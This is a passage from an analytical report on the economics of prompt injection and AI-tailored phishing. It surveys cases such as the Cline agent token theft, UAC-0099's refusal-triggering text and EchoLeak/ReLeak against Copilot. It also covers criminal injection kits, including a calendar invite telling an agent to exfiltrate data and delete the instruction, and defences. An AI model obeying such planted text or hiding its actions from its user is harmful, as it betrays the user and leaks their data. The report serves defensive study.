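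Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how a criminal group called TeamPCP, or UNC6780, has broken into AI software that other programs rely on. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the group steals credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. It also puts malicious files in the folders that AI coding assistants use. These files appear to help the malware avoid detection, so it is doubtful whether they count as prompt injection.

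### Few confirmed cases, many demonstrations

Few injections by criminals or states against chosen targets have become public. The security company ESET found one in a malicious script that UAC-0099, a hacking group aligned with Russia, used against a target in Ukraine (The Hacker News, *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis*, 2026). The group had added a request for help with a nuclear weapon, which may lead an AI tool inspecting the script for defenders to refuse and stop its analysis.

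UAC-0099 benefits from a model's safety training because its planted text only has to make the model refuse, whereas most attackers who plant text need the model to follow their instructions. The group can add the same text to every script with almost no effort, and the text doesn't have to lead to a payment. ESET described the group's aim but didn't say whether any tool had stopped working.

In June 2026, researchers found similar text in a group of Python packages, some of them malicious. They linked earlier attacks in the same series to TeamPCP, but somebody had leaked the malware's source code in May, so other criminals may have been responsible.

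The fake invoices with hidden text that Sublime Security observed in October also count. Together with the attack on Cline, this gives four cases in which somebody other than a researcher running a controlled test planted text for a particular organisation or type of reader:

| Case | Planter | Intended AI reader | Reported effect of the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline bug report | Unknown, probably a bug hunter | Cline's bug-report agent | Very likely the theft of a publishing token |
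| Malicious Python packages | Unknown criminals, possibly TeamPCP | Tools that check software for malware | None |
| Script used in Ukraine | UAC-0099 | Tools that analyse malware | None |
| Fake invoices | Criminals | Agents that handle finance staff's email | None |

The theft from Grok's cryptocurrency wallet also had a chosen victim, but the thief sent his instructions directly to the agent. As of early December 2026, there seemed to be no public, confirmed case of a criminal or a state using planted text to steal a chosen organisation's private data.

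In July 2026 the security company Proofpoint found criminals advertising tools for prompt injection through emails, PDF files and calendar invitations, as Underhill (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. Proofpoint also documented tests of a PDF meant to make an agent find spreadsheets and send them out, but it had not established that criminals were using such attacks widely.

Demonstrations by researchers are far more common. In *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), the security company Varonis showed that a single click could let an attacker use Copilot to steal emails, login codes and company files. According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), four teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July.

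On 3 December, Cato AI Labs disclosed ReLeak, three further flaws that let an unread email make Copilot act against its user. Microsoft had fixed them between September and November, and Cato knew of no real attacks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). News coverage can make such tests look like crimes. The headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) refers to "hackers" and a "campaign", but the work was done by Cato's researchers.

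Cato's researchers had exposed a similar flaw before and complained that "too little progress has been made", as Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. If small teams can keep finding ways into a product that Microsoft defends, a well-funded criminal group or intelligence service presumably could too. A lack of technical skill therefore probably doesn't explain why so few attacks are known.

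### Careful choice of victims, little work on the text

If Herley is right, attackers will put individual effort into victims whose value is concentrated and visible. The fake invoices fit this well, since they went mostly to financial controllers, who can approve large payments and whose job titles are often public. UAC-0099 also chooses its victims, mostly in transport and energy, but for strategic reasons rather than money.

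Cline is a less clear example of a target chosen for its value. Its popularity was public, and its publishing tokens gave access to a huge number of computers. But the attacker seems to have found Cline by watching what Khan was testing, and had just attacked a New Relic repository that contained little of value. A bug hunter may choose a project because its flaw is already known.

Four cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but none shows much work on the wording. Cline's attacker copied Khan's text. The text in the Python packages and in the Ukrainian script would suit almost any AI tool. EchoLeak needed no knowledge of a company's files. In all four, most of the effort specific to a victim went into choosing the target or delivering the text.

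Targeted injections may look as generic as mass ones because an agent can do the research for the attacker. A thief who wants a company's merger plans would normally have to find out who has them and where they are, but an agent with access to the files can search them in seconds. Defenders therefore can't assume that a generically worded injection is part of a mass attack.

Evidence that attackers research their targets carefully is better for other kinds of attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers ask language models to map the finance, security and human resources departments of large companies, so they could write convincing emails to people with access to sensitive data. One attacker tried to identify the exact computer that a valuable target used. These attackers behaved as Herley would expect, but they were preparing to deceive people or break into devices, not to plant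 text for agents.

### Rare, or rarely noticed?

Targeted injections may be rare because attackers have easier options. According to *State-linked actor targets US AI policy experts in credential phishing campaigns* (Jones, 2026), a China-linked group that wanted to learn about US AI policy sent experts ordinary phishing emails in 2026 to steal their passwords. A stolen password lets a spy read a mailbox directly, whether or not the victim has an agent, and without waiting for the victim to ask the agent a suitable question.

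Attackers may also have had fewer agents worth attacking than the publicity suggested. In 2025 Gruss thought that most large companies were still only experimenting with agents because they feared this kind of attack. His view calls for some caution because he sells protection against such attacks, and the explanation is weaker now that many more companies have adopted agents.

Security companies also scan a great deal of email and gain customers by publicising real attacks that they discover. Proofpoint and Sublime looked for injections and found tools, tests and some fake invoices. If criminals were emailing injections to thousands of companies, somebody would probably have caught a successful one.

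The other possibility is that attacks succeed without anyone noticing. An EchoLeak email could tell Copilot not to mention the email, and Reddy and Gujral explain that the employee would have seen what looked like a broken image. In a similar demonstration, ShadowLeak, researchers used an email to make ChatGPT's research agent send data from a Gmail account. Because the agent ran on the provider's servers, the theft might leave no trace in the victim company's own records, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

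The Cline break-in shows how easily people can miss even a public injection. The bug report drew little attention until Bargury went looking for it in February, after the altered release had made the break-in obvious. If whoever planted the injection had kept the token and published nothing, Cline might never have learned of the theft. Bargury could recover the text only because an independent archive copies activity on GitHub, and no such archive exists for private email.

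How many thefts could remain hidden depends on how often a theft becomes public. If each has an independent chance p of doing so, the chance that at least one of n thefts becomes public is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table gives the number of thefts at which this chance reaches 95%.

| Chance that one theft becomes public | Number of thefts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If only one theft in 20 becomes public, dozens could have happened without a confirmed case. Tens of thousands would be very hard to hide, especially if the attackers reused their wording, because defenders who found one could then search for the rest. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore good evidence against mass theft through private channels, but weak evidence against a few careful attacks.

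The small number of known attacks by criminals who want money seems better explained by rarity than by attacks going unnoticed. These criminals eventually have to demand a ransom, sell the data or move funds, and each step gives the victim a reason to investigate. Spies can read stolen documents for years without revealing that they have them, so the number of known cases is a much less reliable guide to what they do.

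AI providers can best find out whether these attacks have happened. Microsoft and OpenAI run the servers on which their assistants read email, and can search their records for signs of an attack once they know what it looks like. Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak suggests that it found no victims, but the part Goldman quotes doesn't explain how the company checked. Regular figures on how many injections providers detect in mailboxes, and how many of those led to data loss, would be far more informative than another demonstration.

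## Rented tools and language models that tailor attacks to each victim

Attackers no longer have to devise injections themselves, because criminals now advertise tools that write hidden instructions for AI agents. Language models can also research a victim and write a personalized email for a few cents. Herley distinguished mass from targeted attacks when only people could do that research.

### Injection tools from $150 a month

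Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes four kinds of tool for sale on closed criminal forums. The tools produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions for AI agents. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month.

Proofpoint published samples of what the tools produce. One is a calendar invitation whose agenda tells an agent to upload data and then delete the instruction. The invitation appears in the victim's calendar even if the victim never accepts it. Another is a PDF of an ordinary confidentiality agreement with hidden text. Antivirus scanners didn't flag the file because it contains no malicious code. Criminals also plan to put instructions in online advertisements, for instance in an image's text description.

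As of August 2026, Proofpoint had found no specific attacks that used these tools, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It is also unclear how well the tools work. Tarre (2026) reports in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* that sellers are still experimenting and that agents may not consistently process the hidden text as intended. Proofpoint suspects that criminals have had little reason to change their methods because deceiving people still works well.

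Criminal interest in prompt injection seems to be growing. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that the security company Bitsight followed 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. Mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, rose 67%. That figure combines three topics, so mentions of injection alone may have grown more slowly, and posting about an attack takes much less effort than carrying one out.

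### What the monthly fee replaces

Finding wording that works takes skill and many trials. Wang, Yin and colleagues report in *Agent Against Agent* (2026) that the strongest earlier automated testing methods often needed tens of thousands of queries to the target, while their own system, once trained, needs about ten per task. At an assumed five cents per query, 20,000 queries would cost $1,000 and ten would cost 50 cents. Attackers can do much of this testing in private, because several widely used agents are open source.

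A seller can spread the cost of that work over many customers. There are no public accounts for an injection tool, but in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of a similar product. They built a tool that researches people online and writes each of them a phishing email. Building it took about 260 hours, which would cost $16,120 at an engineer's wage of $62 an hour.

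Heiding and colleagues then calculated how many people an attacker would have to email to recover that cost. The number depends on the share of clicks that lead to a payment, which they estimated using conversion rates from lawful businesses. The last column below shows the result if the attacker could rent the same tool for $150 a month.

| Clicks that lead to a payment | Emails needed after building the tool | Emails needed each month when renting |
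|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | 2,832 | 27 |
| 2.35% | 9,878 | 92 |
| 0.6% | 45,860 | 427 |

The $150 is the starting price for a different product, so the last column is only an illustration. In this example, an attacker who builds the tool needs a large campaign to make a profit, but one who rents it can start with the staff of one small company. The seller can also earn well, since 100 subscribers would pay $15,000 a month.

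Most criminals cannot build such tools themselves. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, studied how criminals adopt AI, using a database of more than 100 million forum posts. According to the University of Strathclyde, many lacked the skills, time or resources to turn new AI tools into new kinds of crime. AI helped most with hiding patterns that defenders look for and with running social media bots. The study appeared in March 2026, before Proofpoint's findings. A ready-made tool could remove some of these obstacles, but not all of them. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes forum members who can buy access to AI models but still ask each other for help with basic setup.

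Renting also has a drawback that earlier exploit kits had. Customers of the same tool send similar text, so a defender who catches one customer's attack learns something about the others. Security companies can also subscribe to the tool to study what it produces.

### Attacks that are both broad and deep

A rented generator makes mass attacks cheaper. Carlini and colleagues argued in May 2025 that language models would do something more important, by letting attackers treat each of a million victims differently. They start from this formula:

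value = (profit per exploit) × (number of victims) − (cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit)

An exploit is a way to attack software through one of its flaws. Carlini and colleagues use a formula close to Herley's, except that they reduce the profit per exploit by the work of turning access into money.

Finding and exploiting a flaw in a program with 10 million users probably costs much more than in one with 10,000, but not 1,000 times more, so attackers prefer popular programs. To attack that many people at once, they do the same thing to everyone. Ransomware encrypts every victim's files and demands a payment, although some victims have backups and others would pay far more to keep one particular email private. Only a person could find that email, and a person's time was too expensive to spend on ordinary victims, so attackers had to choose between attacking many people the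 same way and tailoring attacks to a few.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether a language model could do the reading. They searched for passwords in half a million emails to and from 150 employees of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001.

| | Conventional scanner | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords found | Just over 300 | Over 600 |
| Share of reported passwords that were real | Just under 70% | Over 95% |
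| Cost of the search | $1.50 | About $60 to $100 |

Using the model to search cost 40 to 67 cents per employee. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the extra cost is justified if a password is worth more than 40 cents. They warn that people emailed passwords more often then, so a modern mailbox would probably contain fewer.

In a second test, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet all of one employee's emails at a time and asked it to describe everyone that person wrote to. It correctly identified an employee who was having an affair with a colleague, which a blackmailer could use and no keyword search would have found. Processing the whole collection this way would cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, that would be $20 per employee, and most employees had no such secret.

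Carlini and colleagues concluded that their attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable, but would not stay that way for long. The price of a given level of model performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 in three years. Another fall of that size would reduce the $20 to roughly between $2 and $0.02.

Cheaper research could also expose little-used software to attack. For $270, a model examined 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each and found 19 real flaws, three of them serious. Carlini and colleagues did not think $90 per serious flaw was profitable for programs with so few users. But a falling price would also give attackers a reason to test the agents that small companies build for their own staff, which they had little reason to do when a person had to do the work.

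### What a personal email costs now

Two newer experiments measured how well language models write phishing emails tailored to particular people. Heiding and colleagues tested their tool on 101 volunteers. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested theirs on about 7,700 people at a university.

| | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
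|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a generic email | 12% | About 4% |
| Clicked on an email tailored by a model | 54% | 10.0% |
| Clicked on an email tailored by a person | 54% | 24.2% |
| Cost of each email tailored by a model | About 5 cents | Less than 3 cents |

The second experiment, by Czybik and colleagues, is closer to a real attack. They started with only an email address for each recipient and used fairly small models on their own hardware, whereas Heiding's volunteers had agreed to receive marketing emails and had told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field. Czybik's recipients had also just been reminded about phishing. However, the university let the emails past its spam filter. Both studies counted clicks, and an attacker needs much more than a click to succeed.

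In Czybik's figures, personalising emails with a model raised the click rate from 4% to 10% for three cents per email, or about 50 cents per additional click. Writing 100 emails by hand took nearly 12 hours, which at $7.25 an hour is 87 cents per email. Each click gained over the model's version cost about $6. The model is therefore more profitable for an attacker who can make $2 from a click, while writing by hand is still more profitable for one who can make $50.

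Some attacks earn too little to pay for rented tools or language models. In the Storm campaign, the most a spammer could spend on personalising an email was $0.000028. Three cents is about 1,000 times that. Even the lowest recent estimate, $0.002 to $0.004 per email in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), is at least 70 times the limit, so a seller of cheap pills would still send everyone the same message.

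Tailoring an injection might or might not be worth the cost. If a generic injection earns $0.002 each time an agent reads it, and tailoring multiplies the yield by 2.5, as it did for Czybik's emails, then tailoring adds $0.003 per reading. That could cover the cost of text at the lowest of these prices, but not a three-cent message.

More information about a victim did not always help the attacker. The people with the most public information were the least likely to click on an email written by a model. Czybik and colleagues found that longer profiles led the models to write vaguer messages, which may be one reason. Prominent people may also be more careful.

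### Letting the victim's agent do the research

Agents could reduce the cost of tailoring even further. In the Enron test, the attacker pays for the search, but when an injection makes an agent search its owner's mailbox, as EchoLeak could with Copilot, the owner pays for the computing. An attacker could send everyone the same instruction to look for the most valuable document, and each agent would carry out a different search, tailoring the attack to its owner at no cost to the attacker.

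This is an inference from what agents can do, and not something researchers have measured in real attacks.

Criminals already run AI at other people's expense by more direct means than prompt injection. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an attack tool that searches the internet for unprotected AI models and uses them to plan break-ins. Symantec discovered it when the operators sent their complete instructions to a decoy. Pogorelec describes a hacking tool that runs on stolen keys to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, so the keys' owners pay for every scan. Neither tool needs an injection, because its users already control the model.

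Free research could greatly lower the amount that each success has to bring in for an attack to break even. In the earlier example, an attack that cost $50 per victim and worked on one in five needed $250 from each success. If the attacker pays only for delivery, at the one cent per email that Heiding and colleagues allow for internet domains, each success needs to bring in only $10, even if the injection works on just one agent in 1,000.

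The planter also no longer needs to know in advance who is worth attacking. In the earlier example, ten of the 1,000 accounts are worth $10,000 each and the rest $10 each. Emailing all the owners' agents costs $10, at a cent per email. If 1% of the agents obey and the planter can collect the full value, he can expect about $1,100. About $1,000 of that comes from the roughly one-in-ten chance that a rich account's agent obeys. Value still has to be concentrated in a few accounts for this to work so well, but the planter doesn't have to be able to tell from outside which accounts those are.

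Searching the documents that agents send back need not cost much. If 10,000 agents each sent back 20 documents the length of an Enron email, a model could search all 200,000 for $24 to $40 at the prices in Carlini's test. Keeping the agents at work unnoticed is harder. A long search by an agent uses up its owner's computing budget and gives the provider more to detect, and the documents still have to leave the owner's system.

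### One fix for every user

An attacker who finds wording that works on a popular model can use it against every agent built on that model. Sharing a model also helps the provider, which can protect all those agents with one update.

In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) explains how Google tries to do this for the AI features in Gmail, Docs and its other office products. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated tests, outside researchers it pays for reports, and public sources. It reproduces each attack, generates variants, and uses them to retrain both the filters around its Gemini models and the models themselves.

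Retraining takes time, so Google also has a central system of fixed rules. These can require the user's confirmation, clean up suspicious links or restrict which tools an agent may use one after another. Staff can quickly change the rules to block a particular attack while retraining continues.

The faster a provider blocks an attack, the less time the attacker has to earn from it. In the earlier payment example, a planter made half a cent per agent visit. If 10,000 agents a day read his text, he makes $50 a day and needs three days to cover a $150 subscription. If the provider blocks the text on the second day, he loses money. A planter who reaches ten times as many agents covers the fee in about seven hours, but is also more likely to attract attention early.

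Gavish doesn't present prompt injection as a problem that Google can solve permanently. He writes that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often, but he gives no rates, so outsiders can't judge how far ahead Google is. A provider's update also protects only the agents that use its service. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers has to install a newer one itself, and an attacker can practise on the old version indefinitely.

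### Many different attempts against several defences

A fix for one wording of an attack may not stop the next, and language models can produce new wordings endlessly. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, examines mathematically what happens when every attempt is different. When thousands of attacks are identical, by contrast, a target's defences usually stop all of them or none.

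Suppose that a target has n defences and that each fails to stop an attempt with probability p. An attempt succeeds only if all n fail, which has probability pⁿ. With N independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

In Lohn's example, ten weak defences each fail 43% of the time, so five attempts have about a 0.1% chance of at least one success. If the number of attempts rises a millionfold, to five million, the defender needs 27 such defences, fewer than three times as many, to keep that chance below 0.1%.

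That is encouraging for defenders, but it may not apply to agents. The formula holds only if defences fail independently, and several filters built on the same language model may all miss the same trick. Ten such filters could then stop few more attacks than one. Lohn also calculates the risk to a single target, while a mass attacker needs only a few successes. If each of 10,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of obeying an injected instruction, the attacker can expect ten to obey.

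Attackers who learn from their failures are more dangerous. Take two defences that each fail 2% of the time. An attacker who has to beat both at once needs 2,500 attempts on average (1 ÷ 0.02²). If he can solve them one at a time, and each stays broken once he has beaten it, Lohn's formula gives:

N = n × (1 − p) ÷ p = 2 × 0.98 ÷ 0.02 = 98

Detection restores much of the defender's advantage. If each attempt has a 5% chance of exposing the attacker, he has only a 0.7% chance of making 98 attempts unnoticed. But this helps only if he practises on a system the defender can monitor. An attacker with his own copy of an open-source agent can make his failed attempts on that copy, then send the victim the version that works.

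### Defence by machine

Defenders can use language models too. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet classify 381 emails as phishing or legitimate, and it was right 97% of the time with no false alarms. But only 18 of the emails were legitimate, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. Czybik and colleagues ran 3,949 of their phishing emails through the university's commercial filters, which flagged only one.

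Heiding estimates that screening costs $3 to $9 per thousand emails. That is less than a cent per email, compared with the attacker's five cents, but the defender has to screen every email. If one email in 100 is an attack, the defender pays 30 to 90 cents for each attack it examines. At Heiding's middle conversion rate, the attacker steals an average of about $1.70 per email tailored by a model, so screening is worthwhile. At one attack per 1,000 emails, screening would cost more than it saved.

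Another approach is to waste the attacker's money. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) proposes decoy computer systems that save each intruder's work, so that one who returns finds everything as he left it and continues. Its designers judge a decoy by how much it costs the attacker compared with the defender. Their decoy costs about 63% less to run than one that uses a language model for everything, but that figure doesn't measure how much attackers would waste. A decoy mailbox full of worthless documents could also waste the money of a thief who relies on hijacked agents, much as people who answer scam letters for fun waste the scammer's time.

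### Getting paid still takes time

Language models have done less to shorten the last step of a theft. Carlini and colleagues had one operate a large bank's website as if it had broken into a customer's session. It navigated the menus and filled in a $500 transfer for about $3 of computing. But the bank requires a second confirmation before it sends money to a new recipient, which would have stopped a real thief at that point.

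Heiding's estimates omit the work of getting the money out, as the researchers acknowledge. At the middle conversion rate and the world's average wage, they put the profit from automated phishing at $98 an hour, compared with $1.20 for an expert who writes emails by hand. The automated attacker spends about 79 minutes sending 79 emails for each $136 success. His profit falls to about $38 an hour if he then spends two hours getting the money out, and to about $9 if he spends ten hours recruiting a money mule and dealing with the bank.

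The hours it takes to cash out accounts limit how much criminals gain from cheaper text. If a gang can cash out only 20 accounts a week, having 2,000 passwords just lets it pick the best 20, however little the passwords cost. AI agents that can make payments on their own would loosen this limit, as would victims who pay a blackmailer in cryptocurrency.

According to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), criminals mostly use AI to speed up routine work and have not taken to fully autonomous attacks the way observers expected.

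### What is left of Herley's distinction

By Herley's definition, which depends on how costs grow, sending machine-written emails is a targeted attack, because twice as many cost about twice as much to write. Yet someone who sends 100,000 personalized emails for $3,000 has far more in common with a spammer than with a spy. In 2010, a cost that grew with each victim nearly always meant an hour of somebody's time, and now it can mean three cents. The size of the cost per victim is now more informative than whether there is one.

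His condition for profit still holds, because it doesn't depend on who does the work. An attacker must gain more from each success than the cost per victim divided by the yield. Cheaper tailoring means that more people's accounts meet that condition. Carlini and colleagues expect many more people to need precautions that used to make sense mainly for officials, the wealthy and political dissidents.

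The argument that there are too few attackers to target everyone now applies to only part of an attack. A language model can study a million mailboxes, so a shortage of attackers no longer protects anyone from being studied. The shortage still protects people whose money is hard to move, as long as moving it takes a person several hours.

Skilled people also keep an advantage against the most valuable victims. In Czybik's experiment, they got more than twice as many clicks as the models did, but the difference is uncertain because only 99 emails were delivered. Heiding and colleagues found no difference. If better models eliminate any advantage people have, attackers will have little reason to write to anyone by hand, and a carefully personal message will no longer suggest that its recipient is an important target.
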